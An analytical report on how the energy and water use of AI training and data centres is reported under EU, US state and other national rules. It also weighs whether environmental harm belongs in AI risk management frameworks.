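Suppose a French developer trains a model on 2,000 accelerators that it rents from a data centre in Spain, from 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027. Each accelerator, including its share of the server, draws 1.2 kilowatts, so training uses about 5,300 megawatt-hours (MWh). The data centre has many other customers. Its computing equipment draws 20 megawatts on average, and the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.25.

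| | Developer's record | Operator's record |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model | The whole site |
| Period | The training run | Each calendar year |
| Energy | 5,300 MWh, or 6,600 with the site's overheads | About 219,000 MWh for 2026 |
| Water | None | Total input |
| Who receives it | AI Office or a national authority, on request | Spanish authorities and the Commission, by 15 May 2027 for 2026 |
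| What the public sees | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it | Spanish and EU totals and averages, plus the site's label if the new rules take effect |

An official with both documents would struggle to connect them. The developer doesn't have to name the data centre, and the operator doesn't list its customers or their models. The training also spans two of the operator's reporting years, using about 3,500 MWh in 2026 and 1,800 MWh in 2027. In 2026 it accounts for 2% of the site's computing energy, too little to identify from the total.

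If the official knew which site the developer used, they could make a fair estimate of the water by multiplying the training energy by the site's WUE. At a WUE of 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, the training would need about 2.7 million litres on site. The public could make a rougher estimate from the new label. An A for water would mean at most about 0.5 million litres, while a G would mean more than 5.3 million, with no upper limit.

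If the developer owns the servers and rents only space, power and cooling, the operator still reports for the site but may need its customers to supply details of their equipment. The regulation allows the operator to collect these details anonymously, so even its own records may not show which customer supplied which figures.

In some cases one of the records won't exist. A training run of this size would probably stay below 10²⁵ operations, so the developer could avoid the documentation by releasing the model openly. If the developer rented a data centre in Texas instead, the AI Act would still apply to a model it sold in Europe, but the data centre's operator would not have to report to the European database.

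## What must be reported elsewhere, and what do companies disclose by choice?

The United States has nearly half the world's data centres but no general federal requirement that they report their energy or water use. New Jersey began requiring these reports in August 2026, California requires large companies to report their emissions, and China, South Korea and the United Kingdom collect energy data from large energy users of every kind. None of these rules requires figures for individual AI models, and voluntary disclosure doesn't supply all the missing information. Only 16 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledge environmental harm as a risk of AI, and the share of new models released with energy or emissions figures has fallen since 2022.

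### The federal gap in the United States

No US federal law requires data centres to report how much energy and water they use or where they get it, according to *As Utility Costs Rise, Durbin Introduces New Legislation To Bring Transparency* (2026), a statement from Senator Dick Durbin's office. There are also no binding federal energy standards specifically for running private data centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

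Fuel burned on site is a partial exception. A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme requires large sites to report their direct greenhouse gas emissions, usually once these reach 25,000 tonnes a year. A data centre would pass that limit by generating about 7 megawatts of its own power from gas around the clock, but not by drawing a hundred times as much from the grid. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end the programme for most industries.

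Federal surveys have produced little data. In a pilot study it reported in 2021, the US Energy Information Administration surveyed 50 data centres and got nine responses. An agency that wants to run another survey must usually spend months getting approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law meant to spare businesses needless forms.

Even less is known about water. The US federal government has never systematically assessed data centres' water use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). The US Geological Survey, which compiles national water statistics, last published a separate estimate for commercial users in 1995. That group seems to have included data centres. Data centres get about 97% of their on-site water from public systems, whose operators typically count it together with other customers' use. Some supply agreements also restrict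 what the two sides may disclose.

Members of both parties have proposed bills to change this. None of the bills below had become law by late October 2026, when *Data Center Legislation Targets Footprint* (Jones, 2026) reviewed several of them.

| Bill | Sites covered | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act (S. 4213, H.R. 9825) | Peak demand of 25 megawatts or more | Annual reports with monthly energy and water use, efficiency and five-year projections |
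| Data Center Transparency Act (S. 5640) | 50 megawatts or more | Reports on electricity, water pollution and air quality |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183) | AI data centres | An EPA study, including carbon emissions per task |
| POWER Act | Sites of more than 100 megawatts that benefit from faster federal permits | Reports to Congress by the Department of Energy |
| Clean Cloud Act (S. 1475) | Data centres and cryptocurrency mines | Powers for two federal agencies to collect annual electricity data |

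Only H.R. 9183 would look at the footprint of AI tasks, and it would do so through a study rather than regular reports from companies.

Durbin's bill, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, is the most detailed on energy and water. Operators would report to their state, or to federal agencies if the state had no system for collecting the data. According to PolicyRisk's summary, states would pass on only anonymised totals, so federal officials couldn't look up a particular site. Legisletter's *S. 4213* reports a federal fine of $20,000 a day for negligent violations. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a 25-megawatt site at full load would spend about $48,000 a day on electricity. The fine would equal about 42% of that amount, but only about 1% of the electricity bill for a one-gigawatt site.

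Congress's power to regulate data centres is also unsettled. A Congressional Research Service report of 3 September 2026, summarised by Legis1, examines the constitutional basis for it. The strongest basis is probably the power to regulate commerce between states, since lower courts have widely held that the internet is a channel of such commerce, but no court has ruled on data centres themselves. Congress also can't order state officials to carry out a federal policy, which may be why Durbin's bill has federal agencies do the job where a state doesn't.

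Congress could use the same powers to reduce reporting by passing a law that overrides state rules on data centres, including those that require operators to disclose their energy and water use.

### New Jersey's public reports

State legislators have moved faster. They introduced more than 200 bills on data centres in 2025, according to Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers*, and mandatory reporting of water use was one of the main trends. Texas has ordered its utility commission to survey data centres' energy and water use and report to the governor by the end of 2026.

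New Jersey's law took effect on 27 August 2026. McKillop and McGowan (2026), in *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, explain that it covers almost every data centre in the state, whatever its size, except those that health care providers use mainly for their own work. Twice a year, each operator must tell the state's Board of Public Utilities:

- the site's total energy use, including cooling, and the energy its computing equipment uses
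- which utility supplies its electricity, and any service agreements with that utility
- its on-site and backup power supplies, with details of their permits
- its total water input and its peak daily input
- its water sources, and whether the water is drinkable or reclaimed

The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026), as introduced in February, did not include the figure for peak water use. That figure matters because a water system has to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, not just the average one. The International Energy Agency estimates that a typical 100-megawatt American data centre consumes 725,000 litres a day on site. If it needed three times as much on a hot day, it would draw nearly 2.2 million litres when gardens and farms also needed more water, and an annual total would not show that peak.

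Accounts differ on how much the public will see. McKillop and McGowan write that the board must post each report on its website within 30 days, and that only some extra efficiency measures from sites with state subsidies stay confidential. Nieto-Munoz (2026), in *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*, describes a public summary and a clause that limits access to the rest. The February text may explain the difference, because it requires the board to publish the main report but makes information submitted "pursuant to this subsection" confidential, without making clear which information that is.

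If the law firm's reading is right, much of the confidentiality will have little effect, because anyone could work out PUE and WUE, two of the confidential measures, from the energy and water figures that the board must publish. New Jersey residents would then know far more about a local data centre than Europeans do, since the EU keeps figures for individual sites secret.

Established sites had to file their first reports by late November, so the board should publish them by late December. Environmental campaigners have criticised the law because nobody independently checks the figures, and some want a ban on new data centres instead. The reporting requirement is temporary, and after three years the board will decide whether to make it permanent. The reports don't separate the energy and water used for AI from what is used for other work, or name the models that a site runs.

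### California's company-wide figures

California's main reporting law, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act of 2023 (SB 253), covers companies rather than buildings. It applies to US companies with annual revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state. From 2026 they must publish their direct emissions and those from the electricity they buy, and from 2027 they must add the emissions of their suppliers and customers.

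SB 253 applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so it should cover OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2027 requirement will matter most for developers that rent their computing, because emissions from a rented cloud service usually count as supplier emissions. Such a developer could report very low emissions in 2026 even if its models used several terawatt-hours of electricity. Figures from 2027 on will be more complete, but they will still combine AI with offices, travel and everything else the company buys.

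A second California law, SB 261, requires companies to publish the financial risks they face from climate change. A federal appeals court suspended it in November 2025 while business groups challenged it on free-speech grounds, but left SB 253 in force. The challenge suggests that even laws requiring only disclosure can end up in court. WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026) calls lawsuits over states' data centre rules "a sure bet".

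California has been more hesitant to require reporting from individual data centres. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on reporting their water use. Another bill, AB 1577, proposed monthly reports on water, efficiency and generator fuel when introduced in January 2026, according to Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting*.

### Energy duties in China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

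Other countries cover data centres under general energy laws. China's Energy Conservation Law requires organisations that use the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year (about 81 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or a constant 9 megawatts) to report their energy use to the authorities every year. South Korea has a similar requirement for anyone who uses at least 2,000 tonnes of oil equivalent, which a data centre would reach at roughly 1 megawatt. Officials in both countries can therefore learn how much energy a large data centre uses, but these laws do not require operators to report what share goes to AI.

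The United Kingdom relies on public annual reports, in which listed companies have had to include their greenhouse gas emissions since 2013. The government extended energy and carbon reporting to large unlisted companies in 2019. The figures cover a whole company, so they are rarely useful for assessing a particular data centre. But the British rule has been in place long enough for researchers to study its effects.

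### What the largest companies acknowledge

Legally required reports of electricity or water use don't show whether companies regard either as a risk of AI. In *Unmitigated?*, an MIT study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched companies' own documents for statements about such risks. Their sample was the 100 largest companies in the world by stock market value in December 2025, plus 100 chosen at random from the next 900.

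The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A program searched the text for 165 terms, such as "AI" and "data center energy", and extracted the surrounding passages. A language model then labelled each passage with any of the 24 risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository, and a person reviewed the evidence before deciding whether the company had acknowledged a risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it gave no figure and described no response.

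Sixteen of the 100 largest companies acknowledged environmental harm, which tied for eighth among the 24 risks. By comparison, 41 acknowledged discrimination and 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the companies that mentioned environmental harm were in computing.

| Sector | Companies in the top 100 | Acknowledged environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software and telecoms | 18 | 7 |
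| Computers and electronics | 14 | 5 |
| Finance and insurance | 21 | 2 |
| Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | 11 | 1 |
| Other manufacturing, farming, mining and construction | 25 | 1 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 8 | 0 |
| Other services | 3 | 0 |

Seven of the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged environmental harm. Only 10 of the 25 that provide AI's chips, data centres or data did so, although experts in an earlier survey had judged these providers more responsible for environmental harm than for any other AI risk.

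For the 1,000 largest companies, the estimate falls to 6.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 9.7%. It combines 16 companies at the top with five from the random sample, each representing nine companies: 16 + (5 × 9) = 61 out of 1,000. Two more from the sample would have raised the estimate to 7.9%. The estimate is precise enough to show that few large companies acknowledge the risk, but not to detect a small change from year to year.

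The study covers Google, Meta and Alibaba but not some of the best-known AI developers. The researchers chose companies by market value, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had no shares on a stock exchange. The study also leaves out model cards, because the researchers were interested in how companies govern AI as a whole. This affects the findings on environmental harm more than those on most other risks, since some developers publish energy or emissions figures only in model cards.

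An acknowledgement can also be uninformative. Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing equipment, warned that AI data centres could use nearly a petawatt-hour (1,000 terawatt-hours) a year by 2030. That is about what the International Energy Agency forecasts for data centres of every kind, and the quoted passage does not mention Advantest's own footprint. Baidu's statement is more useful because it links the computing needs of large language models to the company's own difficulty in cutting data centre emissions.

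Conversely, a company could publish exact figures for its data centres' electricity and water use and still not count towards the 16% if it never connected them with AI. The 16% is the share of companies that describe the problem as an AI risk, not the share that publish environmental data.

### Fewer models come with figures

Developers disclose less about individual models than they did a few years ago. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Sasha Luccioni and colleagues sorted notable AI models into three groups: those whose developers had published energy or emissions figures, those whose developers had given enough information for outsiders to make an estimate, and those whose developers had disclosed neither. The share with published figures grew after Strubell's 2019 work on training emissions and peaked at about 10% of new models in 2022, then shrank as companies released more commercial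 models and kept the details secret.

Companies often disclose the least about the environmental impact of the models people use most. Luccioni and colleagues looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose between many companies' models. In May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the text, and those with published figures handled 2%. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, since most people use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, but including those users would probably not have raised the share of use with disclosure by much.

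The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford University, found a similar decline in companies' overall openness. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in December 2025, although the researchers changed which companies they scored and made the questions stricter. Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, disclosed none of the main environmental information the index covers.

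Google and Mistral are on that list even though, in summer 2025, they published the most detailed environmental figures of any large developers. This is probably because the index assesses one flagship model from each company, whereas Google's figures described a typical Gemini prompt and Mistral's described an older model. A few companies now publish better studies than anyone did in 2022, but most new models are released without any environmental figures.

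The figures in model documentation also need careful reading. Meta's card for its Llama 3.1 models lists training emissions of 11,390 tonnes based on the local grids, and zero after counting the company's purchases of clean power. For Llama 4, released in 2025, the figures are 1,999 tonnes and zero. OpenAI gave no emissions for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, but said training took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. At 700 watts each, the chips would have used about 1.5 gigawatt-hours. That estimate excludes cooling and failed experiments. None of the three documents gives a figure for water.

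Companies have little reason to volunteer more. Saeri and colleagues note that companies that disclose AI risks gain little credit and may attract criticism. Google had roughly this experience when researchers objected to the omissions in its study. The main voluntary scheme for reporting on AI risk management, the Hiroshima AI Process framework, doesn't help much. Its second version, from May 2026, still doesn't ask companies to list the AI risks they are exposed to, so a company can complete it without mentioning the environment.

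### Does reporting reduce emissions?

The best-known evidence on the effects of mandatory disclosure comes from the British rule of 2013. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021), Benedikt Downar and colleagues compared listed British companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, before and after the rule. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant loss of profit margin. Saeri and colleagues cite this as a reason to think AI reporting could change behaviour too.

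They say AI reporting could follow the same sequence as climate reporting, from scattered voluntary statements to a common framework and then a legal duty. But the British duty came four years before the framework they have in mind, which an international task force published in 2017. Governments may therefore not need to wait for agreement on how to report every AI risk before requiring disclosure. However, British companies already had a widely accepted method for counting emissions, and AI developers have no equivalent for a model or a prompt.

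American evidence is more mixed. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Sorabh Tomar, 2023) found that industrial sites cut emissions by 7.9% after the EPA began publishing their figures, apparently because managers could compare their sites with competitors'. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang, 2021) found that emission rates fell by 7% at power plants covered by the same disclosure programme. But owners who also had plants outside the programme shifted emissions to them, which offset the improvement.

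AI companies could do the same even more easily, because they don't have to train models near their users. A developer that disliked New Jersey's law could rent computers in a state without one. A duty to report company-wide emissions, like California's, is harder to avoid because it covers emissions wherever the company operates. But company-wide figures are less useful to people near a data centre, who need figures for that site, so the two kinds of duty work best together.

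Comparison between companies, which seems to have influenced American managers, would also require every company's figures to cover the same things. If one developer reports only the chips in its most efficient data centres and another includes cooling and idle machines, the more honest company will look worse. The British and American studies looked mainly at emissions from chimneys and boilers, which regulators already knew how to measure. Most of AI's emissions come from purchased electricity, so for reporting to have a similar effect, companies would need to publish both location-based and market-based figures and have them independently checked.

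For disclosure to have an effect, somebody must also be able to act on the figures. Investors can put pressure on a listed company, and a town can refuse a permit or negotiate over water. Customers have less influence if every leading developer withholds its figures, because they can't tell which model is cleaner.

Even if all this held, an effect as large as the British one would be small compared with the industry's growth. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to rise by about 14% a year until 2030. A one-off cut of 8% would offset about seven months of that growth.

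## Does environmental harm belong in AI risk management?

Environmental harm belongs in AI risk management, but AI's direct footprint fits poorly among the capability thresholds developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release. Most arguments for leaving the environment out altogether would also justify excluding weapons, cyberattacks or discrimination. The best argument for including it is that developers decide how much computing to use, and no environmental authority reviews that decision.

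### Power plants pollute, and models don't

The simplest argument for excluding environmental harm is that AI models don't cause it directly. A model can explain how to grow a pathogen, but power plants emit the carbon dioxide, and mines and chip factories cause most of the toxic pollution. Even Chin, who treats environmental harm as a catastrophic risk, agrees about these sources. Reducing the harm also takes different people from those who test models for dangerous knowledge. Those testers can't clean up a power grid, and buying wind power for a data centre doesn't require knowing what its models can do.

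Amanta and Wilson (2025), in *The Overlooked Climate Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, object that the energy and water used by data centres are only a fraction of AI's influence on the climate. AI also changes people's behaviour, infrastructure, the economy and politics, and many of those changes do depend on what models can do. For example, a model that reads seismic surveys more accurately is more useful to an oil company. Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, a statement signed by more than 100 civil society groups, calls on technology companies to disclose and end their contracts to supply AI to the oil and gas industry, especially for exploration and drilling.

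The argument about causes therefore works for AI's direct footprint but not for its indirect effects. A developer could test whether a model speeds up oil exploration, much as it tests for help with weapons. Deciding what to do with the result would be harder, because drilling for oil is legal, and a developer that refused to help would be setting its own climate policy.

### Expected costs

A gas-powered data centre emits carbon in normal operation, so its emissions look more like a routine by-product than an accident. Chin notes that no single event triggers the harm. The philosopher Toby Ord goes further, defining a catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events whose total effect is bad. Ord's definition appears in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which argues against it.

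Whether an expected harm counts as a risk depends on the meaning of "risk". Kasirzadeh distinguishes four meanings: an unwanted event that may occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and the probability multiplied by the loss. In Kasirzadeh's example of the last meaning, a medical chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong advice, and each mistake costs $500,000, so the risk is $5,000 per consultation. A guaranteed loss of $5,000 has the same expected value, so a company that ranks its risks by expected loss has no reason to leave out losses it is sure of. Environmental harm is also less certain than the emissions or water use that cause it.

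Chin draws a historical parallel with the damage to the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The damage came from the normal use of appliances that worked as intended. Researchers warned of it in 1974, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals. The case shows that an expected by-product can be a global danger. But it also supports the argument for leaving such dangers to environmental law, since a treaty solved the problem rather than the manufacturers' own safety procedures.

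### Somebody else's job

Electricity, water, air pollution and land use already have regulators. Andy Masley, an independent writer known for challenging claims about AI's environmental effects, wants people to treat data centres like any other industry. Bateman and Masley's *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, discusses the constant low hum that some data centres make, which can severely disturb neighbours while staying under the legal noise limit. Jon Bateman, the interviewer, suggests a better noise standard for every kind of building. A council could adopt one without taking a view on the dangers of AI.

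Campaigners reply that the rules aren't ready. Food & Water Watch (2026), an American environmental group, says the industry is growing without a clear regulatory framework. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes a temporary national halt to give states, local governments and utility commissions time to write protections. Şimşek also thinks the existing mix of voluntary disclosure, market incentives and fragmented national rules is inadequate while companies and countries race to build.

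Environmental law has gaps. xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis without an air permit, and no US federal law makes data centres report their water use. These gaps are mainly a reason to improve environmental law, because a permit that a county can enforce binds a company more firmly than a safety framework the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

### Small beside what?

Masley's best-known argument is that AI uses very little compared with the other things people do. In the interview with Bateman, he estimates that 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts would raise a person's carbon or water footprint by 1%. Growing the cotton for one pair of jeans takes about as much water as a million prompts. In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, Hannah Ritchie, a data researcher at the University of Oxford, comes to a similar conclusion. She used to feel a little guilty about using chatbots but stopped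 worrying after looking at the figures.

In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Masley adds that chatbots may reduce emissions, since people who boycotted them would spend the time on something more polluting. That could be true of someone who chats instead of driving, but it doesn't apply to training runs or to agents that work while their users sleep.

Agents also weaken the case that one person's AI use adds little to electricity consumption. According to Transformer's *We’re getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong*, an average American household uses about 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. A thousand prompts at 0.3 watt-hours each would add 1% to that. Ten agent tasks at 150 watt-hours each, the rough estimate given earlier, would add 5%, which is no longer negligible, though it is still less than most people could save by insulating their homes.

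Transformer cites Ritchie's analysis of an IEA forecast in which data centres' electricity use grows by 223 TWh by 2030, compared with 697 TWh for air conditioning and 854 TWh for electric vehicles. In the IEA's newer forecast, data centres' use grows by 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030, about twice as much. This is still less than the older forecast for air conditioning or electric vehicles, but the gap is much smaller.

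Bennett School (2025), a policy institute at the University of Cambridge, agrees that discouraging personal use of ChatGPT on environmental grounds makes little sense, but it rejects the broader conclusion. It argues that outsiders know very little about the footprint of developing new models, so governments may need to make companies disclose it. This is a good reply, because a person's share of the prompts can't show the footprint of a company's research and training.

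Water needs a different comparison. Willison (2025), in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's estimate that all American data centres used about 0.2% of the freshwater the country consumed in 2023. Undark (2025), a science magazine, agrees that much of the debate over water lacks nuance, but treats carbon differently because greenhouse gases do the same damage wherever they come from and every source has to shrink.

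A national percentage can also hide a large local effect. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* said that a planned data centre in Chile would use a thousand times as much water as a city of 88,000 people. Masley found that the figure came from confusing litres with cubic metres and treating the site's maximum permitted flow as its constant use. Hao had the book corrected. Masley's own estimate is 10–20% of the city's water, a tiny fraction of the original claim but enough to matter to any town in a dry year.

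### Competing for attention

Some people who worry about advanced AI, including Masley, fear that environmental campaigns will distract from the risk of irreversible harm. Masley describes these views as speculative. Public attention is limited, and a politician who bans data centres can claim to have been tough on AI, so voters may see little need for a second law on the models themselves. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise urges campaigners to save their political capital for bioweapons and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

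Local bans may also do little to slow the development of dangerous models. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one American state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked data centres moved elsewhere. The most advanced training happens at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local ban that has stopped any of them. Bans would mostly make AI slower to use and more expensive for the public.

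Others in the same community want an alliance. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* doesn't support a moratorium as good policy, but would tolerate parts of one if that strengthened political opposition to AI. Masley objects partly on grounds of honesty, arguing that safety campaigners who repeat false claims about water to win allies will find it harder to persuade anyone of their own, stranger-sounding claims.

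Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to combine environmental and safety concerns about AI. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he calls the environmental impact very real but not the only concern. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop data center construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI, and its findings open with expert warnings of catastrophe. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* describes Sanders as one of the few to base such a proposal on AI safety, although legislators in at least 12 states have introduced moratoria.

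This evidence concerns elections and legislation, so it is much less useful for deciding whether a company or a standards body should list environmental harm in a risk assessment. Adding it would take staff time and some of the directors' attention. The burden would be small if a separate team did the work, and larger if the people who test AI models for bioweapons risks also had to audit water use.

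### Decisions that no permit covers

Şimşek proposes environmental and health assessments before a model is deployed, and the Green Screen Coalition wants companies to publish a data centre's expected impacts before building it. Both proposals reflect a concern that by the time an environmental regulator sees an application for a site or a generator, a developer may already have decided how large a model to train, how long it should reason before answering, and whether to give it away for free.

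A company's choice of AI model can greatly affect its emissions. Suppose a company handles 2.5 billion prompts a day and can choose between two models, one using 0.24 watt-hours per prompt and the other ten times as much. The smaller model would use about 0.22 TWh a year and the larger one 2.2 TWh. On a grid that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, choosing the larger model would emit nearly 800,000 tonnes more a year, and the company would not normally need an environmental permit to do so.

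Developers already have a reason to save electricity because they pay for it, as they point out, but they don't pay for the climate damage it causes. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a megawatt-hour that costs $80 causes about $76 of damage at the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of $190 a tonne, so the electricity bill covers only about half the full cost.

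A model's footprint can still change substantially after release. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in a year, and moving the same computing to a much cleaner grid can cut its emissions by around 90%. The developer's early decisions mainly determine how much computing people will do, and later decisions determine how much pollution that computing causes. An assessment before release is worth having, but somebody would need to update it.

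### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh offers the most developed argument that gradual harms belong alongside sudden ones. The paper is about existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its ability to thrive. Most writers on AI describe a decisive route, in which a superintelligent system escapes control and causes a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust, and each makes the next one harder to absorb, until a shock that a healthy society would survive causes a permanent collapse.

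An imagined world in 2040 illustrates this. AI-generated propaganda has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems could have ended civilisation alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

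Kasirzadeh compares this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. The paper lists the energy used to train models among AI's social risks, but environmental harm plays no part in its collapse scenario. It could be added, since a grid with little spare capacity is easier to black out, and a region already short of water or food copes worse with a crisis. However, neither the paper nor the evidence on AI's footprint shows how likely such a chain of events would be.

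The paper answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic supports the claim that disruption spreads fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent.

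The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that a realistic model has to be complex, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations to find early warning signs. Until that research produces results, the accumulative route remains plausible but unmeasured.

The accumulation of environmental harm is also a better argument for monitoring the total than for giving each developer its own catastrophic threshold. Data centres cause about 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fuel, and no single model causes more than a small part of that. In line with this, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for dangers that no single bank can see. Central oversight would deal separately with the most advanced models.

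### Who pays, and why companies keep building

The people who bear AI's environmental costs are often not the ones who benefit. The Green Screen Coalition says that the countries and communities most vulnerable to climate change feel the harm first and have the least say in how AI develops. Chin considers this the defining feature of environmental risk. Environmental harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. This matters for risk management because a company's ordinary procedures mostly protect the company, its customers and its investors.

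Masley replies that host communities often gain more than they lose. Loudoun County in Virginia collects about $1.3 billion a year from data centres, roughly half its tax revenue. The data centres use about 10% of the county's water and 3% of its land. Masley thinks most residents would accept the terms if they understood them in full.

Taxes can compensate people who live in the county that collects them, but not a family downwind in another state or a farmer in Sudan whose harvest fails in a hotter climate. Masley also accepts that xAI's data centre added an unacceptable amount of pollution to poor communities in Memphis that lacked the power to resist it. The tax argument is strongest for water and noise, weaker for air pollution, and irrelevant to most of the damage from carbon.

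Competition is another reason to consider environmental and safety risks together. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the writer Naomi Klein argues that the "bigger is better" approach to AI has become a lifeline for the fossil fuel industry. She thinks sustainable AI is possible but would be smaller and more specialised. A company racing to release a larger model has less time to test it and more reason to accept whatever power is available, so slowing the race could ease both problems.

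But risks that share a cause don't always need the same solution. Cleaner electricity would cut emissions but wouldn't make models safer, and better protection against bioweapons wouldn't save water. Racing to build AI doesn't require dirty power either. David Fishman, an energy consultant, told Transformer that eight national hubs hold about 70% of China's computing capacity and have to use 80% renewable energy. The argument is therefore strongest for limiting the overall pace of expansion, which would affect every risk that grows with computing.

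### Would the same arguments exclude other risks?

A fair reason for leaving out the environment should not also rule out risks that safety frameworks or reports already cover.

| Reason for leaving out the environment | Other risks it would exclude |
|---|---|
| The harm doesn't come from a model's capabilities | Discrimination and insecure code, which come from a model's failures |
| It is an expected cost | Discrimination, job losses, gradual loss of control |
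| Existing law covers it | Biological weapons, hacking, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination |
| AI's contribution so far is small | Biological weapons |
| It distracts from irreversible dangers | Discrimination, insecure code |

The argument that environmental harm can be left out because existing law covers it fails most clearly, since almost everything in the developers' frameworks is already a crime. A narrower version, that developers should concentrate on the harms they are best placed to prevent, is more convincing. A water authority can inspect a data centre before it opens without the developer's help, whereas the police may learn of a bioweapon only after someone has used it. This version would leave cooling water to the water authority, but it would not excuse a developer from considering how much computing its own model needs.

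Whether a harm counts as small should also depend on its worst plausible outcome, not on the harm so far. Developers apply this test to biological weapons, which they cover because of how many people an attack could kill. Chin's historical example, the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, killed five people and involved no modern AI. A single model's direct footprint fails the test, though the industry's combined emissions might meet it.

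The argument about capabilities holds if it is broadened to cover all harm that results from a model's outputs, including discrimination and insecure code as well as weapons. A developer could then consistently exclude the direct footprint, such as electricity use. But a model's help with oil exploration is an output, so the developer would have to explain why it ignores the resulting harm.

Expected harms are harder to exclude consistently. Any widely used model will make some discriminatory decisions, yet NVIDIA and Cohere both cover discrimination. Chin attributes gradual loss of control to many AI systems becoming part of society, not to a single event. Job losses also build up gradually, yet Bengio and colleagues kept them in the *International AI Safety Report* while dropping the environment.

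A document that claims to cover harm to society should therefore explain why it omits environmental harm, though a good reason is enough. Kasirzadeh warns of "the risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks leave gaps that nobody monitors. Bengio and colleagues do give a reason, which is that other assessments will cover broader concerns, but the concerns they list are human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. They mention environmental impacts only in a footnote about what the previous edition included, so it isn't clear that they expect any other assessment to cover them.

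### Disputes that data could settle, and others

Better figures would resolve part of the disagreement. If developers published how much electricity they use for research and failed training runs, outsiders could check whether the argument about individual prompts leaves out most of the footprint. Records of blocked projects would show how many data centres moved elsewhere. Inspectors could establish how often sites break their permits. Whether slow environmental damage could contribute to a collapse is also a factual question, but existing data are far from sufficient to answer it.

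Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Someone who sees a safety framework as an emergency brake wants a short list of dangers, each with a point at which the company must stop. Emissions have no obvious stopping point, so they would only clutter that list. Someone who expects a full account of a company's harms would find the same list misleading. Both views can be right because they assume frameworks with different purposes.

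People also disagree about whether AI is worth its footprint. Masley imagines Catholic environmentalists who discover that Protestant churches waste energy and demand that the churches close. The waste might be real, but the demand would depend on a belief that the churches have no value. In the same way, some critics present their judgement that AI is useless as if it were a finding about the climate. Enthusiasts make the same kind of mistake when they count every benefit they expect from AI and treat its emissions as trivial. Recording the size of the harm in a risk framework doesn't settle how much a billion people's use of chatbots is worth.

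### Registers, standards and size limits

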